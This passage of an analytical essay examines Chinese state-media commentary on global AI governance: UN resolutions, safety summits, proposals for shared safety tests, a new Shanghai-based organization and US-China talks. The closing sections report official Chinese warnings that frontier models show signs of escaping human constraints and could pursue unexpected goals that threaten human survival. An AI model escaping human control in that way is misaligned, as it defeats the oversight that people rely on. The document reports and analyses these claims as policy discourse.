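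China had already set up three of the six centres since 2024, for the BRICS countries, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, according to *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* (Chen, 2026), the English version of the People's Daily article of 26 August. The centres for Africa, the Arab states and Latin America were still at the planning stage. Africa and South America are also where data centres are scarcest.

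The weather system shows how a promise can start to look like a result. Xinhua wrote that China "will help" 30 countries use it, and Wang correctly lists it among the things China had just announced. Six weeks later, Chen's Chinese text used almost the same words as Wang's, but in a list of what China was already doing. Chinese verbs have no tense, so the words could describe either a plan or work already under way. In the English translation, which needed a tense, China "has advanced the rollout" of the system in thirty countries.

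It would be unfair to expect results from Xi's July promises by November, but the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of September 2024 was two years old by then and would be a better test. In it, China undertook to hold ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. Wang mentions seminars that China held with the UN, but not how many there were or what the participants did afterwards. Ai and Zhu want the plan to guide all future capacity building, but they don't report any results from it.

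### Export controls and China's own interests

Ding repeats the Initiative's complaint about "malicious" obstruction of the global AI supply chain almost word for word, and blames "some countries" for it. He most likely means the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The US government says it wants to keep the chips from helping China's military. Wang rejects that kind of reason, arguing that some countries turn technology into a security issue far too readily.

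The complaint had some basis for other countries too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including much of the Global South. The Trump administration dropped it that May. Ding gives no examples, though he could have used this one. He also doesn't mention that China put export controls on several rare earth elements in April 2025, which disrupted supply chains in other industries.

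Chip controls are probably not the main obstacle for the poorest countries. Vijay Prashad, who directs the Tricontinental institute for social research and is sympathetic to China, told a Beijing forum in October that some people in Kenya have no electricity even to charge a phone. China News Service's *学者谈人工智能普惠发展* (2026) ("Scholar on inclusive AI development") reported the speech. Ending the controls would help Chinese AI companies at once, but it would help Kenya only indirectly, if Chinese models became better or cheaper as a result.

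The main reason for outsiders to distrust the language of development rights is that it fits China's interests very well. Open models bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Respect for each country's laws and social system also protects the Chinese government's control over what AI may produce at home. And if barriers to AI development violate other countries' rights, then so do American export controls. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, a forum hosted at Stanford University, describes the July conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to "pitch an alternate model" of AI development.

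Chinese scholars answer this, mostly outside the newspaper. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presents open models as a form of cooperation that goes beyond competition, but says that their benefits won't arrive automatically and that people disagree about their risks. In an October article that Guangming Online republished from another Chinese publication, Chen argues that the demand comes from developing countries. He concludes from his exchanges with them that they used to ask whether they could get the technology and now ask whether they can turn it into their own capability. They judge foreign offers by whether the technology suits their languages and regulations, whether they can afford it, and whether it improves production and public services.

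This argument has some support from governments. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity building in 2024. A senior director at AI Singapore told People's Daily that working with Chinese companies was an important sign of AI becoming more inclusive and more representative of Southeast Asia. Governments give up very little by co-sponsoring a resolution, and Singapore is much richer than most of the countries at issue, so these examples don't settle much. But governments can know that China is acting in its own interest and still want cheap models. Whether they are better off depends on the terms, particularly whether they can change supplier later. Prashad, who praises China's example, also warns the Global South against merely supplying the copper and lithium for other people's AI, and calls for "collective self-reliance".

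None of the three Guangming Daily articles quotes a government, company or scholar from the developing countries they are about.

### The same argument in People's Daily

Chen's August article is a good comparison because he is the same kind of author, a vice president of Fudan University who also holds a post at a centre for Xi's political thought. He argues much the same case, that developing countries lack resources and a voice and that China is helping with both.

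He states the claim about development rights more clearly than anyone in Guangming Daily, writing that China has put "the right to development, the right to use and the right to benefit" on the global agenda. He also knows more about the institutions, such as which cooperation centres exist and which are only planned. His tone is milder than Wang's. He opposes stretching the idea of national security too far but never mentions the West or colonialism. Another People's Daily article, published on 11 November, quotes Xi on the need to avoid a "new historical injustice" in AI, which hints at colonial history without accusing anyone of repeating it.

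Guangming Daily therefore adds little to the policy, and Chen is more informative on development rights. Wang adds an attack on Western capital, which is the weakest part of his article. Ai and Zhu add the idea that the divide is partly one of understanding. Ding makes the most useful additions, which are inequality within countries and an ethical minimum that national conditions can't override. Chen asks for respect for every country's "governance choices" but sets no such minimum.

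## How does the paper treat the UN, the safety summits and the risks of AI?

Ding's ethical minimum would need an institution that can decide when a government has failed to meet it. The Shanghai Declaration names the UN as the main channel for AI governance, and Ai and Zhu repeat this in Guangming Daily. Xue, who knows the field better than the paper's other commentators, gives the UN a very small role.

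### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a vote, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first and China the second. Neither is binding. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, so no government had to vote for or against them.

The UN General Assembly adopted the American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, on 21 March 2024. In it the Assembly asks countries to protect personal data and human rights and to monitor AI for risks. The Assembly also resolves to close the AI divide between countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, so the divide was on the UN's agenda before China's resolution. The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsoring countries. China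 joined later and was among the final 123, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

China's own resolution followed on 1 July, with American support and even more sponsors. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages countries to provide training, technical help and research centres. The text is much milder than the Initiative. It replaces equal rights to develop AI with "equal opportunities", which countries should enjoy while respecting intellectual property. The Assembly mentions the risks of open-source AI as well as the benefits, and wants technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse. It also refers repeatedly to human rights, a phrase missing from the English version of the Initiative. These changes were probably needed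 to reach consensus.

The resolution is also weaker on the UN's role than Chinese officials implied. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. But the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation. That covers training courses and aid, but not who should write rules for AI companies.

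Fu immediately cited the Assembly's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI and argued that a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI didn't fit that description.

Wang cites the July resolution in Guangming Daily. Xue cites neither resolution, although the July one would have helped him because in it the Assembly asks developers to take account of many languages in their training data, which is one of his concerns.

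### The Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, put attendance at about 1,500 and listed four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, capacity building, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Governments, companies and researchers can talk at the Dialogue, but it has no power to make rules. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

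Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, attended for the government. The panel presented a report that its 40 experts had written in three months. One of them, Song Haitao, heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("International community calls for inclusive AI governance"), he said that developing countries lack the ability to assess and audit AI systems, and that China was helping them through the UN. His point about assessment and auditing is useful for safety, but the remark about China's help sounds more like a government statement than an independent expert's finding. Xinhua may have chosen to report only the remarks it preferred.

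Two searches found no Guangming Daily news report on the Dialogue, so it is unclear whether the paper covered it. Xue took part in a side event at the Dialogue, but his article mentions it only as a date. On 24 September the paper printed a Xinhua report on the General Assembly's annual debate, *联合国大会热议人工智能发展* (2026) ("UN General Assembly debates AI"). In it, Guterres lists the Dialogue and the panel among the UN's tools, and Trump completely rejects any "globalist" scheme for regulating the AI industry. The reporters add no comment and quote no Chinese official. Trump's refusal is a serious problem for anyone who wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, because many of the leading AI developers are American.

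### China at the four summits

The safety summits are a separate series, and the host government decides whom to invite. The first was at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. China's presence was controversial, and the former prime minister Liz Truss criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting it.

Within weeks of issuing the Initiative, China signed the main text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China and the other signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that developers might face unintended "issues of control".

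Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the summit's opening session. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that the delegation promoted the Initiative and asked for more representation of developing countries. Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) adds that Wu defended the open release of models and said all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as a reference to American chip controls.

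China was not part of the second day's agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, none of them Chinese. Britain's deputy prime minister had said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not suit China. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) quotes a Chinese analyst who called this a "small circle" of American allies. His criticism was reasonable, at least for the part of the summit where governments discussed testing models.

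China took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024 but didn't join the statement that 27 countries and the EU issued there. The Chinese company Zhipu did sign voluntary safety commitments along with other AI developers.

The Paris summit in February 2025 suited China better. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that Xi sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, as his special representative. Zhang ranks far above Wu. The final statement put much more emphasis on digital divides and sustainable development than the Bletchley text had. China signed it with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union, but the United States did not sign. The China Daily article *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025) cites analysts who thought the American absence made the Initiative more relevant.

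At New Delhi in February 2026, China and the United States both endorsed the voluntary final declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations.

Searches found no Guangming Daily reports on the Bletchley or Paris summits. This is weak evidence that the paper didn't cover them, because a central Party paper is unlikely to have ignored a vice premier's trip on Xi's behalf. It is unknown how the paper covered the Seoul and New Delhi summits. In October 2026, Xue doesn't mention any of the four summits, though they are the obvious precedent for the cooperation on testing that he wants.

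### Xue's case for shared safety tests

Xue opens his article with stolen answers to a benchmark, a test that developers use to compare models. A model that has the answers can score well without having the ability the test measures. This is relevant to Xue's main proposal because if other governments had agreed to accept that score, they would all have misjudged the model's ability.

Xue sees 2026 as a "policy window", when governments are moving from shared principles to building institutions. He doubts they are moving fast enough, since frontier models are improving quickly. He also describes four obstacles.

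The first is that the many overlapping bodies, whose results disappoint him, can't combine broad membership with effective rules. This fits the record well. Nearly all governments could accept the 2024 resolutions partly because these require so little of them. A smaller group can agree on stricter rules, but countries outside the group then ignore them.

The second obstacle he describes is rivalry among major powers. He writes that leading countries, which he doesn't name, want to "win" AI. He says they deregulate at home, restrict exports, and sell complete packages of AI technology abroad so that customers can't easily leave. This is a fairly accurate description of American policy. In 2025, the Trump administration began promoting exports of the full American "AI stack", from chips to applications. But Alibaba also sells its models through its own cloud, so American companies aren't the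 only ones that could lock customers in.

He adds a cultural argument about the intelligence divide to the familiar one about resources. Because developers train the main models mostly on English and a few other languages, he argues, other countries are "being defined" (被定义) by others, which is worse than having no voice (失语). He is probably thinking of models whose answers about a country come mainly from what outsiders have written about it. His remedy is open models that each country can adapt, which he connects with legitimate concerns about "technological sovereignty" (技术主权). Open models let a country add its own languages, but somebody still has to collect the texts and pay for the training.

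The last obstacle he names is that national safety institutes follow political blocs. The Bletchley testing list supports him, as does the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024 without China. But China's own choices also contributed to this split. Asked in Paris why China had no such institute, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said it had formed a network with government support so that the many agencies and companies working on safety could all take part, according to 清华大学CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) ("Fu Ying on AI safety and governance in Paris"). That is a reasonable way to organise research at home, but it may leave a foreign institute unsure which Chinese body can commit to a joint test.

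Xue's answer is mutual recognition of safety tests (安全评测互认). If a laboratory in one country tests whether a model can break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon, other governments accept the result instead of repeating the test. Governments first have to agree on methods, what counts as a dangerous result, and which laboratories to trust. The testers also need proper access to the model, which American and Chinese companies may not want to give to a rival country's institute. Xue doesn't discuss access, although it may be the hardest part.

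He is also unclear about who should run the system. He asks the new World AI Cooperation Organization to work on a framework for it, but also writes that test recognition and technical standards can rely more on the International Organization for Standardization and national research institutes. Perhaps he wants the new organization to bring governments together while specialists do the technical work.

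### How far Xue departs from the official line

Xue leaves highly sensitive issues to talks between major powers and within small groups of countries. His article mentions the UN only as the organiser of the Geneva Dialogue. He never calls it the main channel and gives it no task in his division of labour.

This doesn't contradict the official line outright, since a supporter could say that the UN sets the general direction while other bodies handle the details. But "main channel" means little if one set of specialists handles standards, an organization in Shanghai handles capacity building, and Washington and Beijing handle the most dangerous questions. Xue's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that developing countries are structurally absent from AI governance, because it would exclude them from the most important talks.

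His practical argument for it is that the United States won't accept UN regulation, and that a rule on frontier models wouldn't control much of the danger if the United States ignored it. On safety, he is probably right to start with the countries whose companies build the most capable models. But his article would be more convincing if he explained how everyone else could check or influence what those countries agree to.

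Near the end, Xue writes that safety is the premise of development (安全是发展的前提). The Initiative, in the Chinese text published by UNCTAD, gives the two equal weight (发展和安全并重). A government that puts safety first should delay a useful but unsafe model, while one that weighs the two equally could argue that the benefits justify some of the risk.

But Xue's sentence is an official phrase. In a 2016 speech on cybersecurity, Xi said that security is the premise of development and that development guarantees security (the Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security"). Xue uses only the first half, which lets him put safety first in approved words. Much stronger disagreement would be surprising on page 2 of a Party newspaper. He doesn't say that anyone should slow down or stop a model's release.

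### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments signed the new organization's founding agreement in Shanghai ten days after the Geneva Dialogue opened. Laos's technology minister wrote in China Daily that the country is a founding member, according to an October 2026 article on the newspaper's website. The article also quotes Pakistan's representative in Geneva, who hopes the organization will bring modern technology to developing countries.

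Lu Chuanying (2026), a professor at Tongji University, explains the organization's purpose in *中国为什么倡议成立世界人工智能合作组织?* ("Why did China propose the World AI Cooperation Organization?"), published in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao. Lu says its core task is practical cooperation, above all capacity building for the Global South. China will also work with members on safety and governance, and share its experience with open, lightweight models, which Lu contrasts with closed, monopolistic Western AI. A government that joins for the training may therefore also be joining an effort to spread Chinese models and Chinese ideas about governing them.

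Capacity building is the part that most clearly supports the UN. The General Assembly asked other international organizations to do this work in its July 2024 resolution, and a country can train its officials in Shanghai without giving up anything at the UN in Geneva.

If members recognise one another's tests or adopt common rules, a body that China proposed and hosts will be doing safety and governance work that the UN might otherwise coordinate. The UN's panel and Dialogue would still have broader membership, but developing countries might assign their limited staff to whichever body offers money and equipment. The organization is only a few months old, so competition with the UN is still a risk rather than an established fact.

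### The talks with the United States

Xue's preferred channel for sensitive issues was already open when he wrote. Xi and Trump had agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, and the two sides met in mid-September. Xue gives the dates but doesn't say what they discussed. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States had announced the dialogue along with a channel for AI incidents. An incident channel could be useful after an intrusion like those in Xue's opening, because each government could quickly ask the other whether it had ordered the attack or a model had acted by itself.

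The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase also used in the Initiative and in Xue's article. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Neither government put that into a written statement.

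Talks like these can cover subjects that the 2024 resolutions left out, including military AI. But it is hard for anyone else to hold the two governments to an unwritten promise. Wang and Xue both wrote before the Shenzhen meeting, and it is still unclear how Guangming Daily reported it.

### Loss of control and human survival

Xue uses the Chinese term for loss of control (失控) once, in a list with malicious use and misuse. He wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He illustrates the danger with two intrusions but never writes that AI could threaten human survival.

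A month later, Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan, probably a pen name, writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that humans didn't expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

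Qing gives no example of a model escaping constraints, so Xue's article supports the claim better than Qing's own essay does. Qing's remedies are also mild compared with the warning. Because major powers distrust one another, Qing would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. That may be realistic diplomacy, but cooperation on weather forecasts won't reveal whether a model is pursuing goals of its own, which Xue's shared tests would at least check for.

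The two writers agree more closely about the UN. Qing calls it the most authoritative and representative framework but writes that it struggles to coordinate global AI governance, for unspecified "complex" reasons. The essay then names both the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization as platforms that should play an important part. So Xue's doubts about existing institutions were well within what the Party's theory journal would print.

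Guangming Online (光明网) published a similar warning on 6 November, ten days before Qiushi. A law professor from the University of Macau said at the Wuzhen legal forum that badly governed AI could endanger human survival. The reporters gave the remark one paragraph, between a Tencent manager's complaint about pirated videos and a list of problems such as deepfakes.
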